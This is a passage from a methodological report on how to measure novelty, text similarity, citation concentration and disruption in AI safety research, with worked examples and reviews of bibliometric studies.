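The models in that test are from 2024 or earlier, and current ones are far stronger. The test was also artificially hard, since nobody can judge novelty from a methods section without looking at earlier work. *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (2025) used a more realistic set-up. It had a language model compare submissions with related literature, following the way expert reviewers argue about novelty, and checked the results against human assessments of ICLR 2025 papers. *NovBench* (2026) collected 1,684 pairs of papers and expert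 reviews from a language-processing conference and graded models' written evaluations on relevance, correctness, coverage and clarity. It concluded that models need further training to understand novelty and to follow instructions. Good written evaluations help reviewers, but a trend study needs numerical scores, and a model may write sensible comments while giving nearly every paper the same score.

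Hindsight can also bias a model's novelty scores. The training data of a 2026 model shows which ideas from 2022 became famous, so the model may rate those ideas as novel because they are famous, or as obvious because they appear so often in the data. Arts and colleagues raise a similar concern about embeddings trained on papers published after the one being scored. An analyst can give the model only literature that predates each paper, but can't remove what the model learned in training.

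### Choosing a score

The choice of novelty measure should depend on the claim being tested. Counting new phrases can test whether safety researchers have stopped introducing concepts, but testing whether they all draw on the same few sources requires a reference score based on topics. A third claim, that experts learn little from new papers, is the closest of the three to the crowding claim, and only expert judgement tests it directly.

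Any automatic score then needs to be tested on safety papers. A workable test would use about 200 papers from a range of topics and years, with their authors and venues hidden. Four safety researchers would rate each paper for novelty, separately from importance, and name the closest earlier work they know. They should rate papers from all years in the same few weeks, judging each against what people knew when it appeared, so that changing standards don't create a trend. The sample should include some surveys and some known cases of renamed ideas, which should rank near the bottom if the score is good.

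With 200 papers, the trial could detect correlations of about 0.2 and above. The analyst should choose the score using half the papers and confirm it on the rest, because anyone who tries a dozen scores will probably find one that fits by luck. If no score passes, the experts' ratings of the sample are better evidence than an unvalidated score for the whole corpus.

### Why a falling average can mislead

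A validated score can still be misleading when the mix of papers changes. Suppose established safety researchers introduce 0.4 new phrases per paper and newcomers 0.2, in both 2023 and 2025. The average would still fall if newcomers wrote a larger share of the papers in 2025.

| | Established authors' papers | Newcomers' papers | New phrases per paper | Total new phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 80 | 20 | 0.36 | 36 |
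| 2025 | 160 | 640 | 0.24 | 192 |

The average falls by a third although neither group has changed, and the field produces more than five times as many new phrases. If each group g has a share s_g of the papers and an average score m_g, the change in the overall average splits exactly into two parts:

change = Σ s̄_g Δm_g + Σ m̄_g Δs_g

The bars mark averages of the two years and Δ marks the change between them. The first sum measures the change in novelty within groups, and the second measures the effect of the changing mix of groups. Here the first is zero and the second is −0.12, so the changing mix accounts for the whole fall.

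That doesn't show whether the topic is crowded, because newcomers may score lower either through inexperience or because earlier researchers had already used the best ideas. Comparing the newcomers of 2025 with those of 2023, and following the same authors over time, helps to separate the two explanations. If scores fall in both comparisons, the arrival of newcomers can't be the whole explanation.

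Venues need the same treatment. At ICLR in 2022, 75 percent of the accepted papers in Wu and colleagues' data had an average rating of 3 or 4, against 29 percent of the rejected ones. A conference that accepts a larger share of submissions will therefore probably lower the average novelty of its papers. Huang's study of ICLR from 2017 to 2025 shows how selection can distort a trend, though in reviewer disagreement rather than novelty. Among papers that reached a decision, estimated disagreement rose by 0.62 percentage points a year. When Huang included withdrawn papers, whose share had grown from nothing to a quarter, the rise shrank to 0.21 points a year and was no longer statistically significant.

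New-phrase scores also fall artificially for the most recent papers. Arts and colleagues count a phrase only if a second paper uses it, and there has been little time for anyone to reuse a phrase from last month. The version that adds up later uses has the opposite bias in a growing field, because many more papers could reuse a 2025 phrase in its first year than could reuse a 2019 phrase in its first year. Giving every paper the same period for reuse, such as twelve months, removes the artificial fall. Dividing by the number of papers published in that period reduces the bias from the field's growth.

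## Measuring how closely new papers' text resembles earlier work

New phrases and unusual references give limited evidence of what a paper adds. Text similarity uses far more of the paper and can detect a passage that restates an earlier one, even if the author renamed the idea and cited nobody.

An analyst splits every paper into short passages, turns each passage into an embedding, and looks for the passages from earlier papers with the highest cosine similarity. Pairs that score above a chosen threshold count as matches. People then read a sample of the matches to see what the passages in each pair share.

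The right threshold depends on the embedding model, because each model has its own scale. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.109 for 1,000 random pairs of different abstracts under a general-purpose model. Safari and Babaei (2026), in *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT*, used a model designed for scientific papers to compare 13,847 articles with the ten closest articles from the previous two years. Close neighbours should score higher than random pairs, but the average was 0.94 and even the most distinctive article scored 0.81. A threshold of 0.84 would flag almost every article in that sample. An analyst therefore has to set the threshold using hand-labelled pairs from the corpus, and set it again after changing the model.

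Doron-Arad and Mossel tested their threshold of 0.84 on 2,000 passages paired with scrambled copies of themselves, plus 4,000 pairs that should not match. Of the pairs their detector flagged, 99.6 percent were true matches, and it found 81.1 percent of all true matches. It probably misses more in real papers, because another team usually describes the same finding in different words, while a scrambled copy keeps the original vocabulary.

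Their detector also required the two passages to share at least six distinctive words. If A and B are the sets of distinctive words in the two passages, the overlap

|A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|)

had to be at least 0.10. Two passages with 60 and 80 distinctive words, six of them in common, would just qualify. Passages with five consecutive words in common did not count, and neither did passages from papers with a shared author. The detector therefore looks for restated material and ignores copied sentences. Its main result for each paper is coverage, the fraction of the paper's words that fall inside at least one matched passage.

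### Why a growing archive produces closer matches

The more earlier papers there are to search, the better the best match will be, even if nobody's writing changes. Suppose each earlier safety paper has a 1 in 2,000 chance of containing a match for a given new one. The chance of finding at least one match among N earlier papers is

1 − (1 − 1/2000)^N

The 2026 conference tracker lists 215 safety papers from the five years before 2024 and 1,294 from the five years before 2026. A new paper's chance of matching an earlier one would rise from 10 percent in 2024 to 48 percent in 2026 just because there were more earlier papers to compare it with. If new papers were compared with a random sample of 200 earlier papers in each year, the chance would be just under 10 percent both times.

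Safari and Babaei accounted for growth differently, scoring each article relative to others from the same year. This removes the effect of a larger archive but also any field-wide trend, because every year's average becomes zero. Their scores can show whether one group of authors moved relative to another, but not whether the field became less novel.

A fixed pool also has a drawback for testing the crowding claim, because it measures how alike two typical papers are, not how full the field has become. As a field grows, a new paper becomes more likely to repeat an earlier idea, even if any two papers are no more likely to match than before. A study of safety research should report comparisons with both a fixed pool, which can test whether researchers have started to write more alike, and the whole archive, which a funder needs to find out whether a new paper's content already existed.

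### Eight fields from 2015 to 2025

Doron-Arad and Mossel searched CORE, a large collection of open-access research, for papers on astrophysics, bioinformatics, chemistry, climate change, machine learning, medicine, psychology and quantum computing. For each field and year, they compared 300 target papers with 3,000 earlier ones, 600 from each of the preceding five years, so the size and age of the comparison pool stayed constant.

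Coverage was roughly stable from 2015 to 2020, averaging 0.432 percent, and then rose to 1.343 percent in 2025. The 2025 figure was 3.1 times the earlier average (95 percent confidence interval, 2.7 to 3.5). All eight fields ended above their earlier averages, though by very different amounts.

The rise came mainly from an increase in the share of papers with any match, which reached 25.2 percent in 2025. On average, about 5 percent of the text in those papers was matched, and this had changed comparatively little. The absolute amounts are small. In an 8,000-word paper, average coverage would have risen from about 35 words to about 107, less than one passage.

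Few of the matched papers cited each other. Doron-Arad and Mossel detected a citation in 5.3 percent of matched pairs, and a manual check of 176 pairs gave a similar estimate of 6.7 percent. Between 2015 and 2025 the number of matched pairs rose from 290 to 1,310, while the number with a detected citation rose only from 27 to 36. These low rates don't mean that authors hid their sources. If fifty papers explain a method in much the same way, an author who cites one of them will be counted as not citing the other forty-nine.

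To find out whether matching passages made the same point, Doron-Arad and Mossel had one Claude model summarise each passage in at most 20 words without seeing the passage it matched, and another compare the two summaries. The second model classified 614 of the 9,943 pairs with substantive content as expressing essentially the same proposition. Of these, 155 were from 2015 to 2020 and 459 from 2021 to 2025, so the average number per year rose about 3.6-fold. In 2025 there were 139, or one for every 17 target papers.

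In the same figures, about 94 percent of the substantive matches did not express the same proposition, so a high similarity score proves little. Raising the threshold wouldn't solve this, because passages that make the same point can score almost the same as passages that don't. Of two pairs that Doron-Arad and Mossel wrote as illustrations, one, on the atmospheres of distant planets, scored 0.852, and its passages make the same point. The other, on correcting a classifier's overconfidence, scored 0.849, but its passages stress different points and count only as similar.

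Two papers can repeat the same proposition and still make different contributions. For example, they may explain a method identically and then use it to answer different questions. The detector may miss such differences because it used only passages between 15 and 78 percent of the way through each paper. That range usually leaves out the abstract, the start of the introduction and the conclusion, where authors tend to say what is new.

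### How well the rise holds up

Doron-Arad and Mossel tested the trend in many ways. It held when they adjusted for paper length and the mix of publishers, and when they removed methods passages and the most frequently matched sources. It also held when they compared recent papers only with older ones that had similar titles. Direct overlap in wording stayed well below semantic similarity, so copying doesn't explain the result.

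One test is especially relevant to safety research because it concerned machine learning. Coverage in 2025 was 3.4 times its earlier average, or 2.8 times with generic machine-learning passages filtered out. Standard explanations of common techniques therefore account for some of the rise in that field, but not most of it.

They also repeated the study on papers from Europe PMC and arXiv. Europe PMC is a separate full-text database, and fewer than 2 percent of its target papers were also targets in the CORE study. The arXiv check is the closest to safety research because it used papers listed under all three of computational linguistics, machine learning and artificial intelligence. Its pool included every available paper from the preceding five years, so the pool grew over time.

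| Papers | Comparison pool | Text matched, 2015–2020 | Text matched, 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE, eight fields | Fixed at 3,000 | 0.432% | 1.343% | 3.1 |
| Europe PMC, three fields | Fixed at 3,000 | 1.556% | 2.972% | 1.9 |
| arXiv, AI papers | All available, growing | about 0.12% | about 0.34% | 2.8 |

Data from Europe PMC support the direction of the trend but not its size. With the same detector, coverage in Europe PMC was already higher in 2015–2020 than in CORE in 2025, so a single figure such as 1.3 percent means little outside its own database.

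The arXiv result is weaker than it looks, because coverage should grow roughly in proportion to the pool when matches are rare. If the pool nearly tripled, which is likely in such a fast-growing part of AI, that growth alone could explain the whole increase in coverage. Doron-Arad and Mossel treat this check as qualitative.

The way they selected papers could also have contributed to the rise in similarity. CORE ranks its search results by relevance, and they took the top 300 eligible papers as targets. If the database holds more papers from recent years, the top 300 from 2025 may be more narrowly about the search term than the top 300 from 2015, and so more alike. They found the rise in both the higher-ranked and lower-ranked halves of their targets in every field except astrophysics, but both halves come from the top of the list. The arXiv papers didn't come from a ranked search, but the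 pool wasn't fixed in that analysis, so no single analysis in the study avoids both problems.

### Has AI-assisted writing made papers look alike?

Language models may have made scientists' wording more uniform without changing what the scientists study. Doron-Arad and Mossel consider this a plausible contributor, since the largest increase in similarity coincided with the spread of AI writing tools. However, their best-fitting start date for the rise is 2021, before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. That date is uncertain because it is based on only eleven annual figures, but if it is right, something else must have started the rise.

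*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared human and language-model revisions of 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT. When people revised their own essays, the embeddings moved short distances in different directions. Revisions by three language models moved the embeddings further and in a common direction, even when the models were told to make only minimal edits. The models sometimes changed the essays' conclusions as well as their style.

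A small shift of this kind can greatly change the number of matches. Suppose passages' best-match scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.08, and 0.432 percent of them exceed 0.84. Raising every score by 0.033 would push 1.343 percent over the threshold. The entire threefold rise could therefore come from a change that no reader would notice. A modest increase in real repetition would have the same effect, so the size of the rise doesn't help tell the two explanations apart.

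The study of information systems journals gives the wording explanation some support. If AI help with English makes papers more alike, the effect should be largest where authors need that help most. Safari and Babaei compared articles by the country of the first author's institution. After 2022, novelty scores for articles from outside mainly English-speaking countries fell by 0.176 standard deviations (about 7 percentile points) relative to the rest. These articles had previously scored higher, so the gap narrowed. *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (2025) describes a similar convergence towards American scientific prose that began after ChatGPT's release.

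But Safari and Babaei couldn't observe who used a language model, and an institution's country is a rough guide to an author's English proficiency. Topics may also have changed differently in the two groups. Among the 1,079 authors who published both before and after the change, the estimate was similar but not statistically significant (p = 0.104). Because the scores are relative to each year's average, they also can't be used to measure how much of an overall rise in similarity came from AI-assisted writing.

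Other evidence suggests that AI writing style doesn't explain the similarity. In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied grants from the US National Science Foundation and National Institutes of Health. The same investigator's abstracts were closer to recently funded work when they showed more signs of AI use, by about 4 or 5 percentile points for awards at the two agencies. To test whether wording alone could produce this, they had a language model rewrite abstracts from 2021. On average, the rewritten abstracts were almost exactly as far from the previous year's grants as the originals. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), abstracts written by people shared slightly more vocabulary with one another than abstracts rewritten by a model.

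The grant test doesn't settle the question for matched passages, because it used average distances, which can stay the same while the number of very close pairs rises. It also compared AI-written abstracts with human-written ones from 2020, so it would not detect convergence between two AI-edited texts. A 2025 paper and the paper it matches may both have been polished with the same model.

More uniform wording could still explain the rise in same-proposition pairs. The judge was given only short summaries, but a pair reached the judge only if its original passages passed the similarity threshold. If two teams explain the same idea in their own words, their passages may score 0.80 and never reach the judge. Once both teams use the same writing tool, the passages may score 0.85 and count as a new same-proposition pair, although the teams repeat each other no more than before. Summarising all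 the passages first and then searching the summaries for matches would avoid most of this problem.

Research topics can also converge for reasons unrelated to AI writing tools. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much vocabulary random pairs of papers shared in 2.5 million full texts. Computer-science papers became steadily more alike from 2015, though the trend slowed slightly after 2021. They attribute this convergence to researchers gathering around subjects such as deep learning. Biomedical papers also seemed to converge, especially after 2022, but much of that came from standard passages on licensing, disclosures and authors' roles. Most of the biomedical trend disappeared when they removed 105 stock terms.

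AI-assisted wording therefore probably explains part of the rise since 2023, but none of these studies shows how much. For papers on AI, a narrowing of topics that began years earlier is at least as plausible a cause.

Comparing individual papers from the same year doesn't resolve this either, because a paper may belong to a crowded subject whose researchers use AI tools heavily. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimates that in September 2024, AI had modified 23.0 percent of sentences in the half of computer-science abstracts closest to their nearest neighbour, and 18.7 percent in the other half. AI editing could have made the abstracts more similar, or researchers in fast-moving subjects could be quicker to adopt it.

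### Repeating the design on safety papers

The closest work to such a study in safety research compares safety papers with AI ethics papers. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) embedded the titles and abstracts of 1,780 safety papers and 1,775 ethics papers and averaged the similarity between the two groups for each year. This average doesn't show whether safety papers repeat one another, but the corpus would be a useful starting point for measuring that because it is public and includes preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

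The main obstacle is the small number of early safety papers. A pool like Doron-Arad and Mossel's needs 600 papers from each year, and the conference tracker doesn't reach that number until 2025. In the CORE study, about one in 5,500 pairs of target and source papers matched in 2025. At that rate, the tracker's papers would give the following numbers.

| Year of new papers | New safety papers | Safety papers from the previous five years | Expected matched pairs |
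|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 370 | 215 | 14 |
| 2025 | 744 | 576 | 78 |
| 2026 | 999 | 1,294 | 235 |

The number of pairs rises sixteenfold even though the chance of a match stays constant. Fourteen pairs also make a poor baseline, because chance alone can shift the count by about a quarter in either direction. The true rate may well be higher, since safety papers cover a narrower subject than a field such as chemistry. Even so, conference papers alone can't provide a baseline from before ChatGPT. Adding preprints would help, and ETO's broad definition of safety would yield a pool of 3,000 papers, but trends in that larger set might be a poor guide to trends in interpretability or alignment.

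It would be wasteful to discard most of the recent papers to keep the pool small. An analyst can search the whole archive once, record every match, and then calculate what a smaller random pool would have found. If a new paper matches s of N earlier papers, the chance that a random pool of m contains at least one of them is

1 − C(N − s, m) / C(N, m)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A 2026 paper with matches in three of the 1,294 earlier papers would have a 42 percent chance of a match in a pool of 215, the size available in 2024. One search thus gives both the fixed-pool trend and the whole-archive figure. The analyst should do the calculation separately for papers one, two and more years old, since the mix of ages changes as the field grows.

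A matched set of other machine-learning papers would show how much of any rise in coverage is specific to safety. For each safety paper, the analyst would choose a paper of similar length on another subject from the same conference and year. These control papers should come from a few subfields about as large as safety, because machine learning as a whole is far more varied, and each should be compared only with earlier papers in its own subfield. If coverage tripled in safety and rose 2.5-fold in the controls, only a factor of 1.2 would be specific to safety. The comparison would also remove much of the effect of AI-assisted writing if both groups use it equally. The analyst could check that using word frequencies, as Qian and colleagues did for grants.

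A direct test of whether AI polishing makes papers' wording more alike would start with papers published before ChatGPT. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) had models improve 3,000 extracts from older papers on language processing to compare them with recent writing. A safety study could polish whole papers, both the newer ones and the earlier ones they are compared with, and count matches before and after. Suppose polishing raises coverage from 0.4 to 0.7 percent, while coverage in real papers rose from 0.4 to 1.3 percent. Polishing would then explain about a third of the rise, and probably less, since not every author uses a model.

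Finally, two safety researchers should read a few hundred matches without knowing the dates and sort them by what the passages share. Many pairs will probably describe the same benchmark or the same standard attack, as papers on jailbreaking have to do. The important pairs are those where both passages present the same finding as new. Even these pairs only compare single passages, so people still need to code a paper's main claims to decide whether the whole paper adds anything.

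## Measuring citation concentration and disruption

Reference lists show which earlier work researchers used, or at least thought worth mentioning. Citation concentration and the disruption index are both calculated from these lists. Nearly all the evidence on these measures comes from science as a whole, and nobody appears to have published a trend in either for AI safety.

### The top-1% share and the Gini coefficient

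Take 100 papers that have 500 citations between them.

| Number of papers | Citations each | Total citations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 120 |
| 9 | 20 | 180 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 |

The top-1% share is the proportion of all citations that go to the most-cited 1 percent of papers. Here that is one paper with 120 of the 500 citations, so the share is 24 percent.

The Gini coefficient takes every paper into account. Sort the n papers from least to most cited, call their citation counts x₁ to xₙ, and let T be the total. Then

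G = 2(1·x₁ + 2·x₂ + … + n·xₙ) / (nT) − (n + 1)/n

The sum in brackets is 43,200 for these papers, so G is 86,400/50,000 − 1.01, or 0.72. G would be 0 if every paper had five citations and 0.99 if one paper had all 500.

Very different citation distributions can have the same Gini coefficient. If half of the 100 papers have no citations and the other half have ten each, G is 0.50 and the top-1% share is 2 percent. If one paper has 51 percent of the citations and the other 99 share the rest equally, G is still 0.50, but the top-1% share is 51 percent. A study should therefore report both measures.

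### How uncited papers and field size affect the result

Both measures depend on when the analyst counts citations. Suppose only a tenth of the 500 citations have arrived. The top paper has 12, the next nine have two each, and 20 of the next 40 have one each. Or suppose all 500 have arrived, but the field has just published another 100 papers that nobody has had time to cite.

| | Gini coefficient | Top-1% share |
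|---|---|---|
| Original 100 papers | 0.72 | 24% |
| Early count, with a tenth of the citations | 0.80 | 24% |
| Original papers plus 100 new uncited ones | 0.86 | 28% |

The rows differ even though researchers' taste in papers is the same in each. This is a serious problem for safety research because most of its papers are recent. An analyst can reduce it by giving every paper the same citation window, such as 12 months, as with the reuse of new phrases.

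A fixed citation window doesn't remove the effect of growth. Kim, Adolph and colleagues (2020), in *The Influence of Changing Marginals on Measures of Inequality in Scholarly Citations*, studied 6.4 million papers from 1996 to 2014 in health, social sciences, humanities, and mathematics and computer science. They counted citations from the same field within two years of publication. To isolate the effect of growth, they simulated papers whose relative popularity never changed. A paper in the top 1 percent was always 64 times as likely to attract a given citation as one in the bottom 70 percent. The simulated Gini coefficients fell over time even though only the numbers of papers and citations followed the real data.

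The bias arises because citations come in whole numbers. When citations are scarce, many papers must have none, which looks like inequality. The humanities papers averaged 0.24 citations each within two years, so at least three-quarters of them had to be uncited, however evenly authors spread their citations.

Kim, Adolph and colleagues corrected for this by choosing a base year and sampling from every other year to match it. They drew a random sample of the same number of papers as in the base year, then a random sample of those papers' citations with the same total as in the base year. They calculated the Gini coefficient, repeated the process and averaged the results. Most of the apparent fall in inequality disappeared. The share of papers needed to account for the top 20 percent of citations required little correction outside the humanities, because it depends on highly cited papers.

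The same correction would work for safety papers, but the samples would be small. The 2026 conference tracker has only 101 safety papers for 2023, so an analyst would draw repeated samples of 101 papers from later years. The top 1 percent of each sample would be a single paper, so one popular paper could determine the result. Kim, Adolph and colleagues had more than a million papers in one field but still left out a 2004 paper on software for evolutionary genetics because its citation count was so exceptional. The top 10 percent's share of citations would be steadier.

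### Larger fields have more stable favourites

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argued that too many papers can slow a field down, because overloaded readers fall back on work they already know and new ideas arrive too fast for any to hold attention long enough to spread. They tested this on 90 million papers published from 1960 to 2014, with 1.8 billion citations, in 241 subjects. For each subject and year, they looked at how that year's new papers distributed their citations.

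Larger fields had more concentrated citations, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.5 in the largest.

| Papers published per year | Top 0.1% of papers | Top 1% | Bottom 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 | 1.5% of citations | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | just over 20% |

The ranking of the most-cited papers also became more stable as fields grew. Chu and Evans ranked each field's 50 most-cited papers and calculated how closely one year's ranking matched the next, on a scale where 1 means an identical order. The fitted value rose from 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 in one with 100,000. In the largest fields, annual citations to the most-cited papers stayed level on average, while papers just outside the top 1 percent lost about 17 percent a year. Papers published in 1980 that reached the top 0.1 percent typically took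 nine years to do so in a field of 1,000 papers and less than a year in one of 100,000. Chu and Evans took this as a sign that papers in large fields no longer build up attention gradually.

Fields usually grow as they age, so either size or age could explain these patterns. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans acknowledged that they could not directly rule out age. A young field may explore many directions, settle on a few good ones and then grow because of them. When they controlled for the calendar year and for lasting differences between subjects, a tenfold increase in papers raised the ranking correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. The fitted values above imply a rise of roughly 0.25 for each tenfold increase, so the controls removed almost two-thirds of that rise.

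Some of the remaining effect could be statistical. In a small field, the two leading papers might average 10 and 12 citations a year, and chance would put the weaker one ahead about 30 percent of the time. If they averaged 1,000 and 1,200, that would almost never happen. Rankings would therefore become steadier as counts rose, even if researchers read as widely as before.

The Gini result has a similar weakness. The bottom half of electrical engineering papers could hardly have received 43.7 percent of the citations unless the calculation left out papers with none that year. Leaving them out reverses the bias caused by rising citation counts. If every paper has the same chance of being cited and the average rises from 0.5 citations to 2, the Gini coefficient for all papers falls from 0.67 to 0.39, but for cited papers alone it rises from 0.17 to 0.29. Some of the rising inequality in large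 fields may therefore reflect higher citation counts.

Kim, Adolph and colleagues found little change in concentration over much of the same period, but the two studies don't necessarily conflict. Older classics could be taking a growing share of all citations even if citations to papers less than two years old are as evenly spread as ever, and a two-year window would miss that. In mathematics and computer science, the closest of their fields to AI, Kim and colleagues did see hints of a small rise in concentration at the very top from about 2008.

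Safety research is still a small field. The tracker's 999 papers for 2026 would put it near the bottom of Chu and Evans's range, where the most-cited papers change quickly. But safety researchers also read and cite machine learning in general, which is far larger, so they may be as overloaded as researchers in a large field. Chu and Evans could not test this because they studied only whole fields or large subfields.

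### What a concentrated field may have in common

If safety citations are still highly concentrated after these corrections, one possible explanation is that good papers go unread. The field might then have neglected work outside its central topic, and another paper on that topic could be worth less than the attention it takes from other papers. Citation counts alone can't show whether this is happening, because an ignored good paper has the same count as an ignored bad one. Researchers would have to read a random sample of little-cited papers without knowing their citation counts and see how many they wished they had known about.

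Concentration can also come from a shared tool. Chu and Evans give the example of a 1976 paper on a method for measuring protein in a sample, which has been the most-cited article in molecular biology every year since 1982. They say it would be hard to call the field stagnant. Safety papers that test models on the same benchmark would produce the same pattern, though a shared benchmark makes their results easier to compare. To allow for this, an analyst could remove citations from papers that used the cited work's data, code or method. If 90 of the top paper's 120 citations in the earlier example came from papers using it as a benchmark, removing them would cut its share from 24 percent to about 7 percent.

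Authors also cite out of habit, often naming a famous paper in their first paragraph to show what kind of work they are doing, without using anything in it. Chu and Evans found some evidence that crowding encourages this. In electrical engineering, a given author's citations were about 2 percentage points more likely to go to the top 1 percent of papers when the field was ten times larger. Newcomers with different habits therefore can't have caused the whole shift, but the result doesn't separate habit from a sensible preference for reliable work. Reading the sentence around each citation would help distinguish the two, since a citation in a list of ten is more likely to be habitual than one that explains a method.

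### How the disruption index works

A concentrated field could still be changing direction if new papers kept replacing old ones at the top. The disruption index tries to detect such replacement. For any paper, sort the later papers into three groups:

- n_i is the number that cite the paper and none of its references.
- n_j is the number that cite the paper and at least one of its references.
- n_k is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself.

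The index is

D = (n_i − n_j) / (n_i + n_j + n_k)

If the three counts are 30, 10 and 160, D is 20/200, or 0.10. A score of 1 means that everyone who cites the paper cites none of its sources, as might happen after a discovery that made earlier work obsolete. A score of −1 means that everyone cites the paper together with its sources. Researchers often count only citations from a paper's first five years, as *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* (2026) does.

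The third term can be far larger than the other two. If the paper also cites a famous work that 20,000 other papers cite, n_k rises to 20,160 and D falls to 0.001. Most scores are therefore very close to zero, and in Chu and Evans's data a score of 0.0256 was enough to reach the top 5 percent. Citing a famous paper on language models would likewise push a safety paper's score towards zero, whatever the safety paper contributed.

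The index also assumes that a citation shows intellectual dependence. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) points out that many citations don't, and that these add noise to the index. Even if every citation did show dependence, a low score would be weak evidence of low value. A paper that greatly improves an existing safety method may score below zero because later authors rightly cite both the original and the improvement.

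### When twin papers cite each other

A single citation between twin papers can move the index from one end of its scale to the other. Suppose separate teams publish A and B, which report the same discovery. Ten later papers cite both A and B but none of their earlier references, and no other later paper cites any of these works. If A doesn't cite B, all ten papers count towards n_i, and A's score is (10 − 0)/10, or 1, which means completely disruptive. If A does cite B, then B is one of A's references, so all ten papers count towards n_j, and A's score is (0 − 10)/10, or −1, which means completely consolidating.

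Citing a simultaneous discovery lowered the disruption scores of some of the most important papers in physics. In November 1974, two teams announced the same new particle, now called the J/ψ meson, in papers that cited each other. In *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) calculated that the two papers scored −0.11 and −0.64, and would have scored 0.085 and 0.80 without the mutual citations. In 1964, Peter Higgs cited a paper by François Englert and Robert Brout that proposed the same explanation of why particles have mass. His paper scored −0.27, while theirs, which did not cite his, scored 0.15.

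If more teams add a "concurrent work" passage and cite their rivals, average disruption scores will fall even if the papers are as original as before. Researchers who use the index to look for crowding in AI safety could therefore mistake a change in citation habits for a decline in originality.

Kim, Kojaku and Ahn published an alternative in 2026 that doesn't depend so heavily on single citations. Their program follows chains of citations through the literature and learns two lists of numbers for each paper. The "past" vector lies close to the work that the paper builds on, and the "future" vector lies close to the work that builds on it. The score is

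Δ = 1 − cos(past, future)

If later researchers still work in the same area as the paper's sources, the two vectors point in similar directions and Δ is near 0. If the paper started something different, the vectors diverge and Δ rises. Because the chains extend beyond a paper's immediate neighbours, adding one citation usually changes Δ little. The J/ψ papers scored 0.99 and 0.97, placing both in the top 7 percent.

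In the 2025 version of the study, Kim, Kojaku and Ahn tested both measures on 302 papers that had led to Nobel prizes and 278 that editors of physics journals had chosen as milestones. After controlling for citation count, a paper ten percentiles higher on Δ had 1.34 times the odds of being a Nobel paper and 1.23 times the odds of being a milestone. The disruption index had no detectable relationship with either group after the same control. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn also shuffled the citation network while preserving each paper's numbers of references and citations. Many Nobel papers kept their high disruption scores in the shuffled network, so those scores probably reflected the numbers of references and citations rather than what the papers had changed.

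Future vectors can also help find twins, because later authors use papers with the same result in similar contexts. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn searched physics papers for pairs from the same year whose future vectors were closest to each other, and found 18,417. They then read 80 papers that each had more than 300 citations. Of these, 34 acknowledged an independent discovery by another team, and 30 more belonged to sets in which the same authors had spread one discovery over several papers. The search therefore found closely related work for 80 percent of the papers they read, but independent twins for only 43 percent. Both rates come from highly cited papers and may be lower for others.

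The new measure is difficult to use on a young field. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn excluded papers with fewer than five citations when they scored disruptiveness, and recent safety papers would often have too few citations to score. They also warned that measuring change over time requires retraining the model on the citations available at each date. Nobel papers are also an easy test for this measure, as they were for new phrases.

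### The dispute over declining disruption

The best-known claim that science is running short of new ideas rests on the disruption index. In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents and reported in *Nature* that average disruption had fallen steeply since the mid-twentieth century. The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* notes that the finding reached congressional hearings and White House speeches. The finding has since drawn two main objections.

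The first is citation inflation. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) argued in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* that the index falls as the literature grows and there is more to cite. Longer reference lists can lower it. Suppose anyone who cites a paper has a 2 percent chance of also citing each of its references. If the paper has 10 references, 82 percent of the people who cite it will cite none of them. If it has 40, only 45 percent will. Ignoring n_k, D would be 0.63 in the first case and −0.11 in the second. According to The Economist, Petersen and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that disruption may even have risen between 2005 and 2015.

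The second objection, which Vincent Holst and colleagues made in *Nature* in August 2026, is about missing data. If a database has lost a paper's references, n_j and n_k are both zero, and a single later citation gives the paper a score of 1. By their count, the original analysis included about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents with a score of 1, most with no recorded references. When they checked random samples of a hundred, 93 percent of the papers and 98 percent of the patents did have references.

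Such errors produce a false decline if they become rarer over time. Suppose the true average score is zero in every decade, but the database is missing the references of 10 percent of cited papers from the 1950s and 1 percent of those from the 2000s. The measured average would fall from 0.10 to 0.01. VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works, says that correcting the errors removes almost the entire decline. The title of his team's paper makes a weaker claim, that such errors "can partially drive" the decline.

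Park, Leahey and Funk disagree. They had already answered an earlier version of the criticism in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), and *Nature* published their new reply alongside Holst's paper. According to INSEAD, the business school where Park works, they repeated the analysis with the critics' dataset, exclusions and statistical model and still found a large decline. They also objected that one in five works in the critics' sample were non-research items such as editorials, obituaries and children's books, which legitimately have no references. INSEAD describes the remaining decline as equal to the gap between an average paper and one by a Nobel laureate. This comparison is hard to interpret because the index had no detectable link with prizewinning papers beyond their citation counts.

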